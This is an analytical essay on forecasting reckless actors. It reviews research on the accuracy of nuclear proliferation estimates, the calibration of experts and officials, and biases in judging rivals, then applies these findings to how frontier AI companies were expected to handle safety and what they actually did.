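Miller checked several other explanations for the improvement. It was just as large when he compared each country with itself, so it did not come from the agencies switching to easier countries. The agencies were already getting 92 per cent of their judgments right in 1960. President Kennedy, who took proliferation more seriously than Eisenhower had, took office in 1961, and the first important arms-control treaty, the partial test ban, came in 1963. The agencies became more accurate both when they predicted that a country would seek weapons and when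 they predicted that it would not, so they had not merely realised that proliferation was rarer than they had feared.

New staff do not explain the improvement well either. Five of the 13 members of the Board of National Estimates, which supervised the work, left between 1957 and 1958. None of the other original members left between 1958 and 1960, yet accuracy rose from 56 to 92 per cent between the estimates of those two years. Spy satellites, which began flying in mid-1959, are also a weak explanation, because they photographed nuclear sites in countries like China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for American allies. Vaguer wording doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the share of judgments too vague to score fell slightly.

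Miller's appendix also considers whether the analysts were lucky. He compared their reasoning about West Germany and Japan in the 1960s with later histories and found it mostly sound. For example, they saw that West Germans had a reason to want a bomb, because they doubted American protection, but also feared the Soviet reaction. The analysts probably overrated treaties in West Germany and public opposition in Japan.

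### Do analysts exaggerate?

Schneider studied 12 declassified American estimates from 1957 to 1991 and formed a much lower opinion of them. Eight strongly overestimated how many countries would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors balanced out. None was right about every country. He agrees with Miller that the estimates of the 1950s were alarmist and those of the 1960s much better, but he thinks the alarmism returned in the mid-1970s.

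Schneider blames the habit of inferring intentions from capabilities. When analysts had little evidence of what a government wanted, they assumed it would eventually use its reactors and laboratories to make a bomb. In the 1960s most of the countries under suspicion were allies, where American diplomats and soldiers could learn what the government was thinking, but from the 1970s most were developing countries in which the United States had fewer contacts. In a 1985 review, the National Intelligence Council, which approves the estimates, similarly criticized analysts for projecting technical progress in a straight line, giving proliferation "an air of technological inevitability".

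One of Schneider's examples is weaker than it looks. In 1974 American analysts had no reliable information about Taiwan's plans but judged that it would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s. Taiwan never built one, but it worked towards one, and the United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. Schneider says that allowing for American efforts to prevent proliferation doesn't change his results. But in Taiwan's case it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or whether acting on it kept it from coming true.

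*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount later developed into a journal article, examines 16 countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, reports that he counted overestimates of capability in nine of the 16 cases.

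Montgomery's own scoring is questionable on North Korea. American officials had accused the country since 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and he thought the claim dubious. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. The officials may still have exaggerated how far the programme had got in 2002, but their accusation no longer looks like a false alarm.

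*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, by Alexander Bollfrass, compares American, British and West German assessments of the nuclear programs of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Clear overestimates were a minority of the judgments reviewed, and Bollfrass disagrees that analysts habitually exaggerate. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, calling it peaceful, but probably could not deliver a weapon until about 1990. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant but probably never intended to build a bomb.

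Analysts were most likely to overestimate how soon India would build nuclear weapons when they expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, the American agencies thought India would probably decide to develop weapons within a few years and could have about a dozen by 1970. It had none for another two decades. But attention to India's rivals also contributed to the failure to foresee India's first nuclear test in May 1974. In December 1973 the British thought India was unlikely to develop weapons unless China planned a full-scale attack or Pakistan took practical steps towards a bomb. They accepted that India might develop a "peaceful" explosive, but neither they nor the Americans warned of the test. Both had assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

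The West Germans made fewer mistakes of this kind, partly because they made fewer predictions. They had sold Argentina its first power reactor and knew much about both countries' equipment, but they usually described the equipment without forecasting what either government would do. An agency can avoid errors this way and still be of little help to its own government.

Analysts in all three countries usually judged current capabilities well, although the Americans and British appear to have missed Argentina's enrichment plant until it was announced in 1983. They were much less sure about intentions, and extra information did not reliably help, which seems to contradict Miller's account of how the American estimates improved. The reason may be that West Germany and Canada had fairly settled policies that a diplomat could discover, whereas Indian leaders spent years keeping their options open.

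Bollfrass's wider research, which he summarised in a 2018 article for Good Authority, covered American, British, and East and West German intelligence on many nuclear programmes. American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, he found, analysts had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception. Large programmes and those that relied heavily on imports were harder to judge, and those under strict international inspection were easier.

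These scholars disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose an estimate covers 20 countries, three of which will seek nuclear weapons, and the analysts name five, including those three. They are right about 18 countries, so Miller would score them at 90 per cent. Schneider would compare the five named with the three that went ahead and call the forecast a strong overestimate. This seems to have happened with the 1974 estimate. Miller found 89 per cent of its judgments correct, but Schneider considers it alarmist.

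The difference between intentions and capabilities explains more of the conflict between Schneider and Bollfrass. Schneider asks whether analysts correctly predicted which countries would seek or acquire the bomb, while Bollfrass's ten-to-one figure is about how far those countries' programmes had got. An agency can suspect too many countries and still underrate the few that are actually building weapons. In 1982, for instance, American analysts wrongly thought that an Argentine plant was useful only for making nuclear explosives, and by Bollfrass's account they also underestimated Pakistan's progress. The periods differ too. Bollfrass's figure starts in the 1960s, so it leaves out the false alarms of 1957 and 1958.

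The studies still disagree on some points. Montgomery found that the United States usually overestimated capabilities, while Bollfrass found the opposite. Scholars also grade the same documents differently. Schneider counts the 1966 estimate as a false alarm about India, while Bollfrass calls its account of Indian intentions vague but accurate. Bollfrass describes the American assessments of Argentina in the 1970s as accurate in one part of his article and as systematic overestimates in another. The evidence gives good reason to distrust forecasts of a government's actions that are based only on its capabilities, but it does not support a general rule that analysts exaggerate.

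### Experts, analysts and officials

Academic experts have also tried to predict which countries would get nuclear weapons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 47 people made in 1988 or 1997. Each participant estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By the last deadline, in 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had done so.

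The 15 participants who specialised in nuclear matters put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent in 96 per cent of their forecasts, and the other participants did so in 94 per cent. But so few countries declared themselves nuclear powers that, by always answering "no", the specialists would have been right 92 per cent of the time, and the others would have done almost exactly as well as they did.

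When experts gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts. Experts were also more likely to give a high probability to a country that went on to declare itself, doing so in 51 of 69 forecasts, compared with 46 of 111 for non-experts. So knowledge of the subject helped participants distinguish the countries that would declare themselves from those that would not, even though they spent only about a minute on each. Both groups overestimated the risk on average, non-experts by more.

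In 1997, however, the same researchers asked which countries' borders would change or which would lose territory to a secessionist movement, and specialists in such conflicts did no better than anyone else. This time both groups tended to underestimate how much would change. With so few experts, neither result is conclusive, but together they suggest that a forecaster's good record on one kind of act is not a reason to trust their forecasts about another.

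The most encouraging scores come from a Canadian intelligence unit that covered the Middle East. Mandel and Barnes found that its analysts were on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of their forecasts between 2005 and 2011. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they expected. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Treating the vague forecasts as fifty-fifty guesses worsened the Brier score only to 0.097.

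Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, covers 3,622 forecasts. The 2,013 that they could score showed, as before, good judgment and too little confidence, and easy topics did not explain the result. They could not score the other 1,609. The unit's forecasts in the first study covered periods of about a year at most and dealt with many subjects besides reckless acts. One typical forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. A good score on many such questions does not show that the unit would have foreseen a rare surprise attack.

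Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found almost the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them studying at advanced military colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about world affairs were true. Most of their 63,130 judgments were about current facts, but some were forecasts. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 or 58 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

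Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. They had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this ability improved them. Friedman calculated that 96 per cent of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. They were more overconfident about the future than about the present, though this may be because the forecasting questions were harder.

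The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. In one pair of questions, Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. If the same bias occurs when a government asks its analysts "Is this country planning to attack?", the wording of the question will push them towards a false alarm.

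The Canadian analysts probably did better because they worked on a region they knew, had time to research, and wrote for readers who would act on the answer. They also chose many of their own predictions, so they could avoid questions they had no idea about. Friedman's officials answered quickly, without research, on subjects someone else had picked. His results are a poor measure of finished intelligence reports, but a better guide to what a minister or general believes before reading one. They also suggest that seniority does not make a person well calibrated, since 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident as the officials.

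### What carries over to a new technology

A statistical model can also forecast badly, even if it fits past cases closely. A fair test is to fit the model to some of the cases and see whether it can identify the ones left out. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested the leading explanations of nuclear proliferation this way and found that they predicted poorly. Schneider cites Bell's work as a reason why analysts could not forecast proliferation from a country's observable circumstances. *Nuclear proliferation* (2018), a survey of failed predictions and later research, concludes that it may not be possible to find a single theory that predicts proliferation.

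Forecasters have few cases of nuclear proliferation on which to build a model. Schneider counts 40 to 50 countries capable of building nuclear weapons, about 35 that have taken steps towards them, and ten that have acquired an arsenal. There have been many more civil wars, and models of them have improved. But Bara, in the same book as Schneider, explains that slow-changing facts like national income mainly help identify which countries are at risk, and that forecasters need faster-changing data, such as news reports, to tell when fighting will start.

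When a technology is new, forecasters have hardly any past cases to learn from. In 1957 analysts could see that many countries were building reactors, but could not know that about 25 of the 35 that moved towards a bomb would turn back. People forecasting who will misuse a new technology have the same problem, so the American estimates of 1957–58 are probably a better guide to their accuracy than those of the 1960s. The American agencies improved partly because they reviewed their mistakes and could question friendly governments. Forecasters who study a secretive rival, or who never check their old predictions, may not improve as quickly.

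The good record on nuclear capabilities may not carry over either. Countries need large plants and years of work to produce material for a bomb, international inspectors visit many of the sites, and a test explosion usually settles whether a country has succeeded. But a company can decide in an afternoon to skip a safety test on software, and outsiders may never find out.

Overconfidence, however, probably does carry over to these forecasts. Friedman found it in all 19 groups of officials he surveyed and on almost every subject he asked about. When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

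## Why do observers pick the wrong actor?

Overconfidence makes a forecaster's mistakes bigger, but it doesn't determine which actor the forecaster suspects. Scholars have offered at least seven explanations for that choice. Most sound convincing in hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find a bias to fit it. It is harder to predict which mistake a bias will produce.

| Explanation | When it predicts false alarms | When it predicts misses |
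|---|---|---|
| **Observers blame character and overlook circumstances** | The actor is a rival | The actor is a friend, whose lapses they excuse |
| **Observers notice only some of the evidence** | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Observers read capability as intention** | The actor is strong but cautious | The actor is weak but daring |
| **Observers assume the actor reasons as they do** | They would do the act themselves | They would hold back themselves |
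| **The actor deceives them** | It wants to deter | It wants to surprise |
| **The forecaster has something to gain** | Alarm pays | Trust pays |
| **The actor has not decided** | Unclear | Unclear |

Selective attention and indecision could produce either mistake, so on their own they explain little about which one an observer will make. The other explanations can be tested against historical or experimental evidence.

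### Blaming a rival's character

People tend to attribute what others do to their character and overlook their circumstances. The psychologist Lee Ross called this the fundamental attribution error, and the Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* applies it to rival states. A government that sends warships into disputed waters believes it had no choice, but it sees aggression when a rival does the same. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how this worsens the security dilemma. Leaders know they are arming out of fear and assume the rival knows it too. If the rival arms in reply, they conclude it must want to attack.

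Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that observers blame character mainly for behaviour they dislike. When a rival stands firm, they think it is aggressive by nature, and when it backs down, they think circumstances forced it to. A rival could therefore easily get a reputation for belligerence but would struggle to lose it. Mercer tested this on a few European crises before the First World War. A larger 2015 study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges, which suggests that rivals do sometimes conclude an opponent is weak.

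In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), Kahneman and Renshon argued that the biases psychologists had documented mostly push leaders towards suspicion and force. One is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In 2002 Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace proposal that Israel's own government had written, and those who thought it came from the Palestinians liked it less. Another is overconfidence. In a wargame that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked themselves against the other players before starting, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack.

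The wargame also helps explain why observers fail to predict some wars. If leaders overrate their chances, some will start wars that a sensible observer thinks would be foolish, as Putin did in 2022. An analyst who took Kahneman and Renshon's list seriously would therefore worry less about a rival's character and more about its judgment.

Committees do not seem to correct these biases. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues tested several of them in three large group experiments and found groups just as susceptible as individuals. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In a later experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information.

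Strong countries may be especially prone to alarm. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy found that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition, which leads them to overestimate threats. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the writings of American officials during the Cold War.

All this predicts too many false alarms about rivals, which only partly fits the historical record. Kennedy's fear of China is consistent with it. But most of the false alarms in the American nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 concerned friendly countries such as Canada and Belgium, and American defence secretaries underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s. It also doesn't explain Cuba or Sinai, where the analysts knew that the other side was hostile. The tendency to blame character helps explain why people think a rival is dangerous in general,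 but it is less useful for explaining why they expect, or fail to expect, a particular act.

### Seeing it from the other side

In 2016, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to test security dilemma thinking. They published the results in 2024. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the two scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. In both countries, people thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. The Chinese participants saw American intentions far more negatively than the Americans saw Chinese ones.

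Both publics gave the answer that flattered their own country, as Jervis's account predicts. This does not prove that either public was wrong, since one country in a dispute may really be the aggressor.

The researchers also asked some participants to think first about how the other side saw the situation, a remedy that scholars have often recommended. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese participants more inclined to escalate in response to such a step. Abbe thinks this happened because the Chinese participants already saw the United States as a threat, and thinking about its point of view strengthened this belief. She suspects that Americans might now react in the same way, because their opinion of China worsened after 2016. It has since recovered a little, with 27 per cent holding a favourable view in 2026, up from 14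 per cent in 2023.

Other attempts to calm people have not worked much better. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded participants of things that scholars expect to reduce mutual fear, including trade, nuclear weapons and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced participants' sense of threat.

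The survey participants were ordinary citizens, not officials. That may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public and concluded that scholars exaggerate how much the two groups differ. Still, unlike officials, survey participants have no staff, classified reports or responsibility for what happens next.

Taking the other side's view sometimes makes people more cooperative. In an experiment reported in The Journal of Politics' *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Americans were asked to consider the outlook of India's or China's leader before giving their opinion on a climate or nuclear weapons treaty. Doing so hardly changed many participants' support for the treaties, but it moved Independents and moderate Republicans a good deal. Abbe describes a simulated arms race between Canadian participants in which pairs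 reached peaceful outcomes more often when both players were good at seeing the other's view, but less often when they felt more sympathy for each other.

People who try to see the other side's view can still get it wrong. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested this with 839 people in the United States. Half rated how far climate change or illegal immigration threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who shared the worry did better than chance. Those who did not share it guessed within the range of real answers less often than random guessing would have, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They were evidently trying, but had the wrong idea of what a worried person was like.

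Sharing a party or ideology mattered less than agreeing that the issue was dangerous. So analysts who see their own country as harmless will struggle to imagine why another government fears it, even when they have good information and nobody is lying to them.

### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents to learn which evidence people use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. They covered three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the American view of it during Reagan's second term, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She found that leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, than on the evidence many theorists expect observers to use, such as an adversary's actions that required real sacrifice or changes in its armed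 forces. Intelligence agencies relied on the adversary's weapons and troops, which they had the staff to count.

Leaders could also choose which of an adversary's costly actions to treat as evidence of its intentions. Between 1975 and 1980 the Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts, and in 1979 it signed a treaty limiting its long-range nuclear forces. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the interventions in Africa as evidence of Soviet expansion. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, found them much less alarming.

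Personal impressions can mislead. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Six months later German troops marched into Prague. But Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that the Soviet Union was changing. Yarhi-Milo did not score the accuracy of the judgments, because that would have required knowing what the adversaries intended at the time. Her work therefore can't settle whether leaders who rely on personal impressions judge adversaries less accurately than agencies that rely on measures of military strength.

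She also explains little about when observers will change their minds. She predicts that hawkish leaders will be slower than others to accept reassurance, but not when any of them will. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of dictatorships rarely show what their leaders thought.

An agency that spends most of its time counting a country's weapons can easily start to treat them as evidence of what the country intends to do. Of the seven explanations, this one fits the early nuclear estimates best. The agencies suspected countries with reactors and good engineers, including Canada, which had no reputation for aggression. It also explains an error that hawkish biases can't. Israeli analysts failed to anticipate Egypt's attack in 1973 because Egypt's weakness in the air reassured them.

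Capability is still useful evidence. A government without uranium or plutonium can't build a bomb this year, whatever it wants. Observers go wrong when they keep using capability to choose among the many actors that could all carry out the act.

### Assuming the actor reasons as we do

Intelligence officers use the term "mirror-imaging" for the habit of assuming that other people share one's own thoughts, which psychologists call projection. The term is confusing because the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used "mirror image" in 1961 to mean that Americans and Soviets each saw the other as the aggressor.

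People sometimes fail to consider another person's point of view even in very simple tasks. In one experiment that Abbe recounts, participants moved objects around a grid, following instructions from a partner who could not see all the objects. Americans failed to allow fully for what the partner could see in 24 per cent of trials, while Chinese students almost never failed. A later study found the mistake among both British and Taiwanese participants, so the difference between cultures may depend on the task.

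An experiment by Daniel Ames and colleagues (2012) is closer to a real forecast. American adults said whether they wanted military activity in the South China Sea to decrease, then judged what Chinese citizens wanted. The Americans preferred de-escalation but generally thought the Chinese would choose to escalate. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume the Chinese shared their preference, while those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and bent on dominance.

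An observer can fear one actor too much and another too little at the same time, perhaps because they stereotype the unfamiliar actor and project good intentions onto the familiar one. NASA's trust in Boeing looks similar, though nobody has tested whether projection caused it.

Observers who project their own attitudes onto an actor make different mistakes depending on those attitudes. Before the Cuban missile crisis, cautious American analysts expected the Soviet Union to be cautious too. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who was already racing to build an atomic bomb, expected Germany to be doing the same and warned of a German bomb. Anyone assessing a forecast can therefore ask what the forecaster would do in the actor's place, which is usually easier to find out than what the actor intends.

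Sometimes projection makes people more accurate. In another study, American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, though the groups were quite alike. American adults who first thought about what they had in common with a Chinese student made better estimates.

### Bluffing and hiding

An actor that wants to deter an attack has reason to look more dangerous than it is, as Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein did, while an actor planning a surprise has reason to look harmless. Deception can explain why observers overestimate some actors and underestimate others, but an analyst who knows what an actor wants can guess whether it is exaggerating or hiding the danger it poses.

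Hiding something can also cause a false alarm later. A former Argentine official recalled that the nuclear attaché at the American embassy had asked to inspect a secret uranium plant that satellites had photographed. The Argentines camouflaged everything and let the attaché leave without talking to anyone, and the official said he lost his job as a result. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* concludes that the plant was probably for naval fuel, but many scholars have since taken the secrecy as evidence that Argentina wanted a bomb.

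Observers misread honest signals too. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises three experiments that Quek published in 2016. Players whom he had randomly made more determined were more willing to pay to show it, but their opponents backed down less often than the players expected. Quek also compared the signals China sent just before and just after it decided on war in 1950, 1962 and 1979, and found that they changed. An analyst who had learned to read China's signals before the decision could have misread them afterwards.

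### What the forecaster stands to gain

Outsiders can often see in advance what a forecaster would gain from being believed. During the missile gap scare, the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave high estimates of the Soviet force, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. An outsider who knew the services' budget interests could have predicted this disagreement, but not the CIA's high estimates, because the CIA had no missiles to buy. Politicians also had reasons to repeat the alarm, and Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1960 election campaign.

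Forecasters have a reason to trust a country that buys from their own. West Germany sold nuclear technology to Argentina, and its intelligence service didn't mention the uranium plant in a July 1985 report, even though Argentina's president had announced the plant in November 1983. The omission looks like a favour to a customer, but the same service had told the government in 1974 that Argentina could produce its own nuclear weapons in a relatively short time, a warning that could have hurt sales.

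Financial researchers have enough forecasts to compare them properly. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied analysts' advice on American companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Companies recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold their shares later did worse than companies recommended by analysts at other banks. The result shows that forecasters with a client to please can be too trusting on average, not just in a few notorious cases, although a falling share price isn't misconduct.

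### When there is nothing to detect

Sometimes an observer fails to detect an actor's intention because the actor hasn't formed one. India is the clearest example. It authorised theoretical work on nuclear explosives in the 1960s, restarted work on a device in 1972 and tested one in 1974, but it did not decide on an arsenal until 1989. In August 1972 American analysts estimated a roughly even chance that India would test a device in the next several years and call the test peaceful. That was a fair description of a government keeping its options open.

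Evidence of preparation is easy to misread. In 1985 West German intelligence picked up an unconfirmed report that India's leaders had ordered continued work on a thermonuclear weapon. India's nuclear scientists were pressing for an arsenal, and the government had set up a committee to study the idea. But the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, opposed nuclear arms and was probably using the committee to stall the scientists.

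Indecision may also explain why the nuclear estimates improved for Canada and West Germany but not for India. However, this explanation can excuse any failed forecast, so it is convincing only where its own records show that the actor was still undecided.

### How much character tells you

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, makes the strongest case for explaining states' behavior by their circumstances. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete as a result. If so, studying their leaders' characters is a waste of time. But his theory gives the same forecast for every great power, so it can't help anyone predict which of two would be more reckless. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, thinks differences between states matter, because deterrence is the usual way to handle a greedy state but may lead an insecure one to arm further.

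There is good evidence that regimes and leaders differ in how readily they start conflicts. In 2012 the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military conflicts. Military juntas and dictatorships in which one person controlled everything did so more often than other governments. Dictatorships run by civilian elites who could hold the leader to account did so no more often than democracies. An observer who distrusts all autocracies equally therefore ignores a useful distinction.

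Leaders' backgrounds and advisers also help predict aggression. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start military disputes. Kertzer and three colleagues analysed 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that aggressive decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the debate, whatever the president's own leanings.

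Even accurate averages for types of government can badly mislead a forecaster about a single actor. Suppose there are 100 governments, 20 of them one-man dictatorships. Each year 8 per cent of the dictatorships start a serious dispute, compared with 4 per cent of the other governments. Over ten years the dictatorships start 16 disputes and the others start 32. A forecaster who names only the 20 dictatorships every year raises 184 false alarms and misses two-thirds of the disputes.

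Observers also draw conclusions from regime type that the evidence does not support. In an experiment by Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, Americans thought democracies would be less resolute than autocracies in a dispute, and a group of elite decision-makers agreed. In 2018, Mark Bell and Quek found that the Chinese public was reluctant to fight democracies, a reluctance many people assume only democratic publics have.

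An actor's own record is usually more specific evidence than the type of actor it is. China's record helped Robert Johnson forecast how it would behave with a nuclear bomb. Companies' fines and emissions, as recorded by the ratings firm KLD, predicted their later conduct better than their good works did.

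## Which AI companies were expected to cut corners, and what did they do?

Frontier AI developers have short track records, so people who forecast their conduct have relied heavily on what the founders said. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly because their founders expected someone else to handle AI badly.

### The fear of Google DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, worried that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would end up with far too much power. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Their emails became public years later, after Musk sued OpenAI.

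OpenAI's founders named an actor but no deadline, so nobody can score their forecast properly. They mainly feared that one company would build AGI and control it alone, which has not happened. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used this design for its GPT models. As of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have models of similar ability. OpenAI may have helped prevent the monopoly its founders feared, but it also gave Google a rival to race against.

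The founders soon began to suspect each other. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and that for the same reason they opposed a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left the board a few months later.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Someone relying on the charter would have expected OpenAI to be the company that slowed a race down.

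### Google waits, then hurries

By 2022 many people in the industry thought Google was too timid. It had announced a fluent chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but would not release it to the public. Two of the engineers who built it left to start their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation.

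Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than two months after that. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard had pleaded with the company not to launch it. One wrote that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that the manager responsible for Google's AI principles had overruled her team's judgment that Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had agreed to a limited experimental launch. Google did make people join a waiting list, which reduced the danger.

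Google held back, as forecast, until a rival released a popular chatbot. The same executives then changed course within weeks, which is hard to explain by the company's character.

Google later fell short of a clearer promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers pledged to be open about how they assessed the risks of their models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but didn't publish a safety report on it for about three weeks. Google called the release experimental, but sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the pledge.

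OpenAI was under similar pressure. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. In 2023, it had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders resigned.

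### Anthropic and the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to put more weight on safety. They had a version of their chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for research and did not release it until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had waited until Claude was closer to what other companies already offered.

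Many supporters concluded that Anthropic would never release a model that advanced the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said Amodei had given him that impression. But Anthropic never published such a promise, and its pitch to investors was better evidence of its plans than its public essays were. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the pitch included plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In it, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

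In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and by 2026 Anthropic's models were among the world's strongest. One of them, Mythos, could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and publicly released a successor with added safeguards in June 2026.

The expectation that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier was therefore wrong. This does not make Anthropic reckless, because a company can build the most capable model and still take every precaution it promised. Anthropic's supporters had counted on it to slow the race, but it became one of the main competitors.

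### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Critics of Meta worried most about its release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. In June 2023, after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked, two American senators warned the company about fraud, malware and harassment. Meta kept publishing weights, but one of its worst documented lapses was in its rules for chatbots. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that these internal rules had allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed those passages.

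Musk's warnings about AI would have misled anyone trying to forecast his conduct. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. In July 2025 xAI released a frontier model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, called this reckless or irresponsible, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the release. Around the end of 2025, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women and some of children. xAI tightened the rules only after an outcry from several governments.

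Chinese developers also had a poor reputation for safety. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a DeepSeek model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons, though he did not think the model was dangerous yet. Amodei competed with DeepSeek and supported restricting China's access to AI chips, but he was describing the result of a specific test.

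The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison, grading nine developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. None of the three Chinese companies in the July 2026 edition had published a full safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks. One of them, DeepSeek, failed, as did xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. The other two, Z.ai and Alibaba, ranked above xAI. Anyone who expected Chinese companies to be reckless and Western ones to be careful would have misjudged several of the nine.

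### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. As quoted by PC Gamer, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models develop faster than the safeguards. Other developers soon adopted similar policies.

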